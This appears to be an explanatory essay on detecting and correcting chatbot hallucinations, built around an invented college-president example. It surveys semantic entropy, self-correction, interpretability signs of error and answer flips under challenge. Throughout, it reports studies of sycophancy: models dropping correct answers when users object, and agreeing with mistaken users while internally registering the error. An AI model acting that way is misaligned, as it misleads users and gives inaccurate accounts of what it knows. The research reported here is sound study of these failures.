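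The researchers had GPT-3 write a passage and then 20 more on the same subject, choosing words with some randomness. In one version of the method, a language model reads each of the 20 and decides whether it supports a given sentence from the first passage. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If the answers for "Thomas Whitfield took office in 2019" were three "yes" and 17 "no", the score would be 17/20 = 0.85, a strong sign that GPT-3 made the claim up.

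The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages containing 1,908 sentences. Human annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly wrong, so a program that flagged every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. The method still detected false sentences considerably better than measures based on the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own words. It does not need those probabilities, so anyone can use it on a commercial chatbot. A successor, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a simpler module that counts how often the response's words appear across the repeated answers, treating near-synonyms as the same word.

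Answers can be hard to compare because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Ruth Okafor" and "The president is Ruth Okafor", for example, mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other. The researchers then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that Guo and colleagues later applied to multiple-choice answers.

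Suppose a user asks for the president of Alder Falls in ten fresh conversations and gets Marsh four times, Price three times, Okafor twice and Whitfield once. The entropy is

H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would make this 1.28, but the order of the results is the same.

| Ten answers in fresh conversations | Entropy in bits |
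|---|---|
| Okafor 10 | 0 |
| Okafor 9, Marsh 1 | 0.47 |
| Marsh 4, Price 3, Okafor 2, Whitfield 1 | 1.85 |
| Ten different names | 3.32 |
| Marsh 10 | 0 |

A chatbot could abstain or search the web whenever the entropy was high. It couldn't safely pick the most common name, because in the third row that name is Marsh, which is wrong, even though the right answer came up twice.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of model and question set, with ten answers to each question. On average, semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. These were open models from 2023, but the basic idea still works on newer ones, as Kalai and colleagues found when they had models abstain if two answers disagreed.

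Grouping answers by meaning can raise false alarms. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and treated the model as uncertain, though both answers were right. Something similar could happen if one answer about Alder Falls were "Ruth Okafor" and another added the date of her appointment.

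For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues combined repetition with follow-up questions. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might have answered, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. This is good evidence for the general view, since both approaches used the same model and the more specific questions were better at exposing its errors.

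### When the same wrong name keeps coming back

In the table above, ten answers of "Marsh" have the same entropy as ten answers of "Okafor". Farquhar and colleagues say they designed the method to find confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and not errors that a model has learned from its training data and gives every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a more recent paper on the same problem, describes confabulation in similar terms. If most of a model's training data about Alder Falls names Marsh, the model may name him in all ten conversations, and the user may take this agreement for confirmation.

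A study at Washington State University gives some idea of how often ChatGPT's answers vary and how often its errors repeat. Mesut Cicek and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, repeating every question ten times. According to the university's *AI gets a D*, the free version was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, when it ran on GPT-5 mini. It judged only 73% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times. For several others, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

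ChatGPT also seems to have repeated many of its errors. If the 80% is an average over all the answers in the same test, the 27% of hypotheses that ChatGPT didn't always get right contributed only seven percentage points of correct answers. An even mix of right and wrong answers would have contributed 13.5. So ChatGPT must have been wrong about many of these hypotheses most of the time, and probably about some of them all ten times. It also recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses, which suggests a persistent tendency to answer "true". Repeating the question would not expose that tendency, though it would expose the five-five splits.

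Judging whether research supports a hypothesis is harder than naming a college's president, and a true-or-false format makes agreement by chance more likely, so the percentages don't apply to presidents' names. But outdated text can still make a chatbot favour Marsh as consistently as ChatGPT favoured "true".

### Asking for evidence for and against

A user needs information from outside the model to catch an error the model repeats every time. Mike Caulfield, known for SIFT, a method teachers and librarians use to check online claims, has a simple way to ask for it. In September 2025, he argued that a "wrong" response is often just a first pass over what people believe, and that users should ask for a second. kau.sh's *sorting prompt* quotes his advice to do this "without putting a thumb on the scale".

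Willison (2025) describes Caulfield's main example, a photograph said to show a woman named Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode, which searches the web and writes an answer, usually handled the photo correctly but occasionally repeated the misinformation about it. When Caulfield followed up by asking for the evidence for and against the photo being real, AI Mode began its reply without taking a side and ended by firmly concluding that the photo was fake. Another of his follow-ups asks for the latest information on an issue, how it changes the analysis, and a link.

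Both follow-ups suit the Alder Falls example. A user could ask, "What is the evidence for and against Daniel Marsh being the current president?" This question doesn't imply that the answer is wrong, as "Are you sure?" does, and it gives a chatbot with search something to look for. Caulfield's *The End(s) of Argument* lists "Are you sure?" as a bad follow-up, based on what he calls a very minimal test. The request for recent information is probably better still here, since a search could turn up dozens of old pages that name Marsh and only a few that name Okafor. A chatbot that went by the number of pages would choose Marsh, but one that looked at the dates would choose Okafor.

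Caulfield's later post, *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, reports on more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, which he scored with an automatic grader he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and asking for evidence helped most. He suggests that a second question gives the model more time and more context, and he advises users who want a good answer not to read the first one. Asking for evidence in the first question worked less well in his example about a bowling company, because AI Mode missed the sociological debate he had in mind and replied as though he were planning an evening out.

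Caulfield's tests are weaker evidence than the published experiments. He gives no figures, built the grader himself, and did the work while helping Google with a training course. His tests also concern claims that a user already wants to check. When a reader asked about questions that only ask for a fact, as "Who is the president?" does, Caulfield replied that he expected the prompts to work just as well but found this harder to test.

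Asking for evidence on both sides worked in the photo example, but it can also lead to the wrong conclusion. A chatbot without search, when asked for evidence that Whitfield is president, might invent a press release and an inauguration, much as ChatGPT invented page numbers for Little. Those inventions would be in the context when the chatbot weighed the two sides, and the commitment view predicts that they would pull its conclusion towards Whitfield. Even if the chatbot correctly names Okafor, it may produce evidence against Okafor when the user asks for it, and a reader may then think that the matter is in dispute. The user can guard against this by asking for links and opening them.

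### Whether a model can correct itself without help

The main objection to relying on follow-ups is that reconsidering an answer adds no information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside feedback. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying. One likely explanation is that judging a solution can take the same skill as producing it, so a model that made a mistake may also miss it on review, or may "correct" a step that was right.

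This is compatible with the results for Chain-of-Verification, which also used no outside information. Huang and colleagues studied reasoning, while Dhuliawala and colleagues tested factual lists and biographies, in which a model can improve its answer by removing the weakest claims. Chain-of-Verification also replaces a general instruction to review the answer with specific questions and hides the draft. But the objection fully applies when a user asks a chatbot without search to "check again" whether Marsh is president.

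Later researchers disputed the finding or tried to overcome the problem. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treats the weakness as a "blind spot" that developers can measure and reduce. Others have trained models to correct themselves. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cites an early example from 2024, in which Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

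Many current chatbots also work through a question at length before they reply. Developers can train this habit on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer and reward a model that finds its own mistakes along the way. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to how well current models correct their maths. But reasoning can't produce the name "Ruth Okafor" if it isn't in the model's training data or context. It could still help indirectly, by exposing a conflict between Whitfield's supposed start date and Marsh's term, or by leading the model to search because a college may have changed presidents since the training cutoff.

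Search makes a bigger difference because it supplies the outside feedback that Huang and colleagues' models lacked. The chatbots in the BBC news test mainly went wrong when they missed the right page. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, another account of that test, reports that every model did worst on questions in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%, and that the models often cited English-language pages in reply. A student asking in Hindi about an Indian university might therefore get a president's name from an outdated English page.

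Chatbots with search can also get their sources wrong. MediaPost describes a test in which researchers gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Newer models have replaced those tested, but someone still has to open a link to confirm the source.

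*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends combining several safeguards, including semantic entropy, retrieval and Chain-of-Verification, to reduce the risk of hallucination in medicine. The same combination makes sense for the Alder Falls question because each safeguard can catch a different wrong answer. Asking the question in ten fresh conversations would probably show that Whitfield is wrong, asking about Helen Price's post would rule out Price, and checking the college's July 2025 announcement would rule out Marsh.

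## Does the model have any sign that its answer is wrong?

A user who writes "Are you sure?" gives the chatbot no information about the invented Alder Falls College. If the chatbot then changes its answer from Thomas Whitfield to Ruth Okafor, and the change isn't just luck, something inside it must have marked Whitfield as the weaker answer. The four views differ on whether such a sign exists. If the model simply lacks the fact, it may have no sign at all, and a follow-up can only trigger a new guess. The commitment view allows for a sign that the model's earlier words override, and the sycophancy view allows for one that the user's words override. People who recommend well-chosen questions must assume that the sign exists and that a question can bring it out.

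The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why a model might state a falsehood confidently. The model may not recognise the error, or it may recognise it and answer anyway because its training rewarded pleasing people.

### Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest way to look for a sign is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models for their best guess and a percentage for how confident they were in it. To test calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and checked how many in each group were right. Accuracy tended to rise with stated confidence, so the percentages carried some information, but all four models consistently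 overstated their accuracy. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

The choice of questions may have made the models look worse. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. They also excluded questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?" The results therefore provide little evidence of how confident a model would be in an outdated name such as Daniel Marsh.

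In a second experiment, the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in how the model chose the words of its answer. In every model, the more often the most common answer came up, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. If o1-preview's most common answer about Alder Falls were Whitfield, in 30 runs out of 100, that answer would have about a 30% chance of being right. So the variation in a model's answers can be a better guide to their accuracy than the percentage it states, but a user who asks only once doesn't see that variation.

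Tests of newer models also suggest that they have some sign of when they are wrong. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and keep its answer only if the two runs agreed. About 87% of the kept answers were right, while only about a third of the dropped ones would have been. (Both figures are calculated from the published rates.) Without a second run, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to attempt, far more often than on those it answered only when told to guess. So it had some sign, though an imperfect one, that affected whether it answered.

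### Confidence before and after a task

A Carnegie Mellon University study, published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025, tested whether chatbots could judge their own performance after a task. Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues had people and four chatbots answer trivia questions, predict American football results and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their performance before and after each task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account of the study for the university, reports that both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. In Cash's example, people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would then estimate about 16.

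Gemini did worst. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. This is strong evidence that it couldn't assess its overall performance, but weaker evidence about single answers, because a model could have some sign that one answer is doubtful and still be bad at combining twenty such signs into a total. The researchers also collected their data over the two years before publication, so the chatbots are now old.

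Confidence that matches accuracy on average may also fail to show a user which answers are wrong. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster on the same project, reported that ChatGPT's confidence in its football predictions closely matched its accuracy overall. Yet neither the chatbots nor the people were much more confident in their right predictions than in their wrong ones. Gamma, a statistic that is 0 if confidence has no relation to being right and 1 if right answers always get the higher confidence, ranged from 0.05 to 0.24. Football results are hard to predict, so a low figure is perhaps unsurprising, but the same could happen with presidents. A chatbot that named 20 presidents, got 10 right and stated 50% confidence in each would be perfectly calibrated, but its percentages wouldn't help a user choose between Okafor and Whitfield.

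Cash still suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer, though high confidence is much less informative.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats such statements, rather than uncertainty that an outside observer infers, as the true test of whether a model can assess its own knowledge. By that standard, the 100 repeated answers don't count, because the researchers calculated the frequencies and the model never had access to them. Signs that researchers find by looking inside a model have the same problem to a greater degree.

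### A familiar college with an unfamiliar president

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers that represent a word into new numbers, and researchers can search these for patterns, often called features or directions, that accompany a particular idea. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) searched for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because changing the features changed the answer, the test shows that the model was using them.

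They also found a pathway that makes the model say by default that it can't answer. When a name is familiar, "known entity" features suppress this pathway and the model answers. On their account, hallucinations can occur when the model recognises a name and these features suppress the pathway even though the model lacks the fact in question.

The Alder Falls question could easily cause such a misfire, because the only name it contains is the college's. If the training data contained plenty of text about the college's courses and sports teams but hardly any about Okafor, the familiar college name would suppress the "can't answer" pathway. The model would then give some president's name, perhaps Marsh's or an invented one. If it had never encountered the college, the default might have held, and the model might have said "I don't know". The model may therefore be more likely to give a wrong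 name for a college it partly knows than for one it doesn't know at all.

This account of Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method studies a simplified replacement for the model, so they check its results by changing features in the original.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied recognition more systematically in small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions that were active for one group and not the other. One direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry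 Men", but not for the real names. It was also more active for songs released after the model's knowledge cutoff, which suggests that its activity depends on what the model has learned.

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, even one about a famous player. Removing the direction made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" direction had a smaller average effect, but it led the model to invent facts about a player called Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. So researchers can read this sign, and it also helps determine whether the model answers.

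A model can recognise a name and still have the wrong fact about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Changing the recognition features still affected the model's answer, even though the underlying fact was wrong. A model would presumably recognise both President Marsh and the college, and nothing in this mechanism would mark his name as out of date.

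The mechanism might respond to Whitfield's unfamiliar name, but only after the name has appeared. If a user started a new conversation by asking "Who is Thomas Whitfield?", the name would already be in the question and could trigger the default reply. This may partly explain why GPT-4 rejected so many of its own false claims in new sessions, although the snowballing experiments didn't examine the model's internal workings.

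### Signs that reverse during a conversation

If a follow-up is to bring out a sign, the sign has to survive until the user asks. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this at Google DeepMind, mostly on the open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in another. A simple statistical classifier then learned which direction in the model's internal numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. If φ is the classifier's score for an answer, the separation over a set of questions is

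margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the right answers look more factual inside the model, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every true answer. After two example questions with false answers, the margin turned negative. Gemma's accuracy fell from 99.0% with no earlier conversation to 11.8%, mostly because it was following the instruction to answer falsely. The direction may have tracked the reply the conversation called for rather than the truth. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second classifier on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

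The more robust direction also reversed, but only on the subject under discussion. In one conversation, an AI discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After both, the margin for general facts stayed about the same, and Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly. For questions about chakras, the margin turned negative and Gemma's accuracy dropped from 77.8% to zero. A science-fiction story changed the margin much less than a conversation in which the model had played a part. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being argued. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the changes reflect the role a model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it has learned.

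This would support the commitment view if it also happened with ordinary facts. After several messages about President Whitfield, a classifier reading the model's internal state might classify his presidency as true while still classifying unrelated facts as usual. But a few messages about a college are a much weaker influence than a conversation in which an AI declares itself a god. The researchers also took their readings after the answer was written, so they can't tell whether the direction helped produce it.

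The researchers also tested a follow-up by adding an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user asked for a review of the earlier replies and the model criticised them. The margin moved back towards the right answers, though not all the way. The added text contained the criticism as well as the request, so the request alone may not have been enough to cause this shift.

### Whether a correct answer is there to override

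Some researchers think a model that agrees with a mistaken user first arrives at the right answer and then overrides it. The usual evidence comes from *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions preceded by a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average.

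To find at which layers the user's opinion took effect, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into an answer, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers showed no clear preference. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model began to favour the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had.

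With the user's opinion present, the right answer never became strongly preferred at any layer, so the opinion seems to have prevented a correct answer from forming. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a late override of an internal representation that was already correct, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support. The user's opinion also came before the model had answered, whereas a follow-up challenges an answer the model has already given.

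Wang and colleagues then replaced Llama's numbers at layer 32 with those from a run without the user's opinion, and its rate of agreement dropped by 36%. This shows that the late layers carry the effect. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, so replacing its numbers is almost the same as replacing the finished answer, and the test can't show where the user's influence began.

The logit lens shows only which answer a layer favours. A model could favour the user's answer and still carry information that the answer is wrong. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for such information in the attention heads of twelve open models. Attention heads are the components that move information from one word to another. He ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then ranked them again by how differently they responded to users with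 right and wrong beliefs. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%.

When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. He concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the signal, since agreement nearly tripled without it. It is less clear that the signal is present every time a model gives in to the user. Pandey's measurements are averages over many prompts, and in Gemma's case they would include the 72% on which it didn't agree with the user. The evidence that factual accuracy survives when the shared heads are switched off is also uneven. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing on a balanced true-or-false test.

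Pandey's comparison of two versions of Llama 70B is more persuasive. Meta's later training cut agreement with mistaken users from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap between the two lists of heads fell only from 79% to 71%. Training seems to have changed how the model used the signal more than whether it had one. But all the tests used single messages, and models may differ internally. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions similarly, while Llama 3.1 8B represents them more separately.

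### Asking again after the model has given way

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a model accepts a user's wrong answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then pressed a specific wrong answer for up to four messages, ending with an appeal to authority. Once the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and tried different continuations from that point.

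In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, researchers took 46 such conversations, changed what the model could see of the earlier messages, and repeated the question word for word.

| What the model could see before the repeated question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including its wrong answer | 16 |
| The original question and its right answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
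| Nothing | 41 |

A conversation doesn't change a model's stored numbers, so the right answer could be expected to return once the pressure was no longer in view. The 16 right answers given with everything still in view are more interesting, because they show that the false answer didn't always block the true one. Other models recovered far more often, and their concessions often lasted only one reply. A small DeepSeek model gave the right answer in the same conversation all 62 times, and Qwen 3.5 9B did so 143 times out of 159. Six larger models that the researchers reached over the internet gave the right answer a combined 79 times out of 87 in the same conversation and 75 out of 87 in a fresh one.

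The wording of the conversation history also affected how often models repeated the false answer. In 167 conversations, they repeated it 70 times when the history stated it as fact, but only 13 times when the history presented it as an unverified quotation.

These results show that a model can still retrieve a fact, but not that it has any sign its current answer is wrong. In the Llama experiment, the repeated question came with an instruction to disregard earlier claims, and the researchers didn't look inside any of the models. They also chose facts the models could reliably recall, so the results don't cover a name a model invented.

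The answer that comes back is not necessarily the true one, either. The researchers tried checking any changed answer by asking again in two fresh conversations. With this check, the two models they tested went from 163 right answers out of 200 to none when the user had supplied a genuine correction. Similarly, a model that had learned Marsh's name would return to it even after the user had pasted in the announcement of Okafor's appointment.

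### An experiment that would settle the matter

A model can contain information that researchers can read but that has no effect on its replies. Ferrando and colleagues and Pandey come closest to showing that a model uses a sign, because when they changed the sign, the model's behaviour changed too. But neither study tested what happens when a user questions the model's answer.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would ask an open model for the presidents of several thousand colleges, each in a fresh conversation. Using half of the colleges, they would look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the right names from the wrong ones. They would then test it on the other half, before and after a follow-up question, in case it reverses as Lampinen and colleagues found. They would ask "Are you sure?" in every conversation and count how many right and wrong names the model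 dropped. Finally, they would rerun the same conversations with that direction suppressed and, for comparison, with a random direction suppressed.

Suppose the model normally dropped 60% of its wrong names and 20% of its right ones, but dropped 40% of each when the researchers suppressed the direction. The model must then have been using the sign to decide which answers to give up. If it dropped 40% of each even without the suppression, and the direction still clearly separated right names from wrong ones, the researchers could read the sign but the model would not be using it. They could then ask more specific questions, such as when each president took office. If the model now dropped more wrong names than right ones, these questions would have led it to use the sign when "Are you sure?" had not.

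The follow-ups would have to avoid suggesting a name. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points, which is large enough to hide the effect under study. Colleges that had recently changed presidents would need to be counted separately, because the model may show the same internal sign for an outdated name as for a correct one.

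## Is an answer that changes under challenge more likely to be right?

In an invented example, a chatbot says that Daniel Marsh is president of Alder Falls College. When the user asks "Are you sure?", the chatbot apologises and names Helen Price instead. The user has to decide which name to believe, if either. Someone who thinks the question made the chatbot check its first answer will lean towards Price, while someone who puts the change down to sycophancy will lean towards Marsh.

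Many studies report a flip rate, which is how often models change their answers. In the FlipFlop experiment it was 46%. A user can't tell from a flip rate which name to prefer, because it counts harmful changes, helpful changes and swaps between two wrong names alike.

### Equal flip rates, opposite results

Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions about college presidents correctly, and a tester then challenges every answer. The chatbot changes 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. It corrects 20% of its wrong answers and replaces another 40% with a different wrong name.

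| First answer | After the challenge | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same right name | 49 |
| Right | Wrong name | 21 |
| Wrong | Right name | 6 |
| Wrong | Another wrong name | 12 |
| Wrong | Same wrong name | 12 |

The chatbot changed 39 answers when challenged, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. The new name was right in 6 of those cases (about 15%), the original name in 21 (about 54%), and neither in the other 12 (about 31%). A user who sees this chatbot change its answer is therefore better off with the first name, though it will still be wrong nearly half the time. The 61 answers the chatbot kept are somewhat more reliable than the original set, since 49 of them (about 80%) are right.

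Another chatbot could also start with 70 right answers and change 39 answers in total, but change only 9 from right to wrong, correct 27 wrong ones and replace 3 wrong names with other wrong names. Its flip rate would be the same 39%, but its accuracy would rise to 88%, and the new name would be right in 69% of the changed answers.

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that a challenge turns wrong, b the share of wrong answers it turns right, and s the share of wrong answers it turns into other wrong ones. Then

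accuracy afterwards = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)b

chance that a changed answer is right = (1 − a)b / [ah + (1 − a)(b + s)]

Challenging a chatbot raises its accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of its first answers that are right, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it abandons. A chatbot that starts at 70% accuracy must correct wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it abandons right ones, and one that starts at 90% must do so at more than nine times the rate. Challenging an accurate chatbot is therefore risky even if it is fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

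### Doubt without a name

Users often object and suggest another answer in the same message, which makes it hard to tell which of the two made the chatbot change its answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varied them separately. In each follow-up, the user asked again, agreed, or said that the answer was wrong. The message could also suggest an answer, either the true one or a plausible false one. Every version followed the same first answer, so only the last message differed.

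The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 short-answer trivia questions. Its first answers were right on 119 questions (59.5%) and wrong on 81.

| The user's message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers repaired, of 81 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, discouraging changes | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 | 55.5% |
| Agrees with the answer | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
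| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States the true answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the true answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |
| States a false answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a false answer | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |

After the bare challenge, 60% of the right answers became wrong and 15% of the wrong ones became right. Tran doesn't report how often one wrong answer replaced another, but it was at most 69 times. So when the answer changed, the new one was right 8% to 14% of the time, and the old one had been right 47% to 86% of the time. These figures are worse than the invented ones above. Any reply that lacked the right answer counted as wrong, so some of the 71 replies that went from right to wrong may have conceded without offering a new answer.

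Tran concludes that the model changes its answer in response to the answer a user states, not the user's stance. That holds when the model corrects wrong answers but not when it loses right ones, since "I think that's wrong" contains no answer and still made the model abandon 71 right answers. Tran compares the effect of this phrase to added randomness, which fits a model that drops its answer without having a better one ready.

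The message that discouraged changes isn't quite a neutral re-ask either, because it included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." "Again, briefly." is closer to neutral, and it also did slightly more harm than good. Twenty-seven everyday rewordings gave similar results. Without a stated answer, they led the model to correct a wrong answer on 2.6% of all the questions, compared with 27.5% when the user gave the correct answer.

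Other models followed the same pattern for repairs. Across eleven more combinations of model and question set, asking again repaired between 0 and 11 answers out of 200, while an objection with the true answer repaired at least 48. (A check by a language model lowered one of these counts, for Mistral-7B, from 49 to 39, because some replies mentioned the true answer only to reject it.)

Errors that a model repeated when asked again were especially hard to correct. By the tenth message, asking again had corrected three of Qwen's 81 such errors, and starting a fresh conversation had corrected none. When the user offered the option of abstaining, the model abstained on 94% of these wrong answers but also on 62% of the right ones. Stating the true answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. In two replications on four models, with the methods fixed in advance, every message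 that didn't state an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors under the main scoring rule.

The result for fresh conversations is weaker evidence than it looks. Tran's models normally chose the most likely word every time, so asking the same question in a new conversation could hardly produce a different answer. A commercial chatbot that picks its words partly at random may well give a different name.

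Evidence rarely corrected an error unless it contained the answer. Tran gave four models one sentence each from documents about the question. The best sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while the best one without it corrected 2% to 12%. On questions the models had got right, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A user who pasted in a paragraph about Alder Falls's new library that didn't mention the president could therefore lead a chatbot to abandon the correct answer, "Ruth Okafor".

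The user also couldn't judge a change by the model's stated confidence. When an objection included the true answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose to 84.5%, but its stated confidence fell. The model was also asked whether its own answer was true, and the probability it assigned to "true" was a better guide. After users had argued for false answers, this probability still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 73% for stated confidence. Ordinary chatbot users don't see that probability. These confidence results come mainly from one model, and Tran tested no commercial chatbots.

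### Two challenges, four models

Some larger models respond differently from Qwen2.5-7B to a challenge that gives no reason. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. Each first answer was followed by "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, and the study counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

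| Model | Challenge | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 84.5% → 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 84.5% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 65.5% → 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 65.5% → 24.5% |
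| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 66.5% → 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | 66.5% → 57.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 36.5% → 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | 36.5% → 38.5% |

After "Are you sure?", at most 78% of Gemini's changed answers were right, compared with at most 8% of GPT-5.2's. Any changes from one wrong answer to another would lower both figures. Asking this question can therefore be a sensible check on one chatbot but a bad idea with another. The models differed mostly in how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, which ranged from 1% to 71%, while how often they corrected wrong answers ranged only from 9% to 35%.

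No wording of the challenge was safest for every model. GPT-5.2 lost more right answers after the mild question than after the flat contradiction, and Claude did the reverse. Some of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation between attempts, since Saadat and Nemzer didn't test a neutral repeat of the question for comparison.

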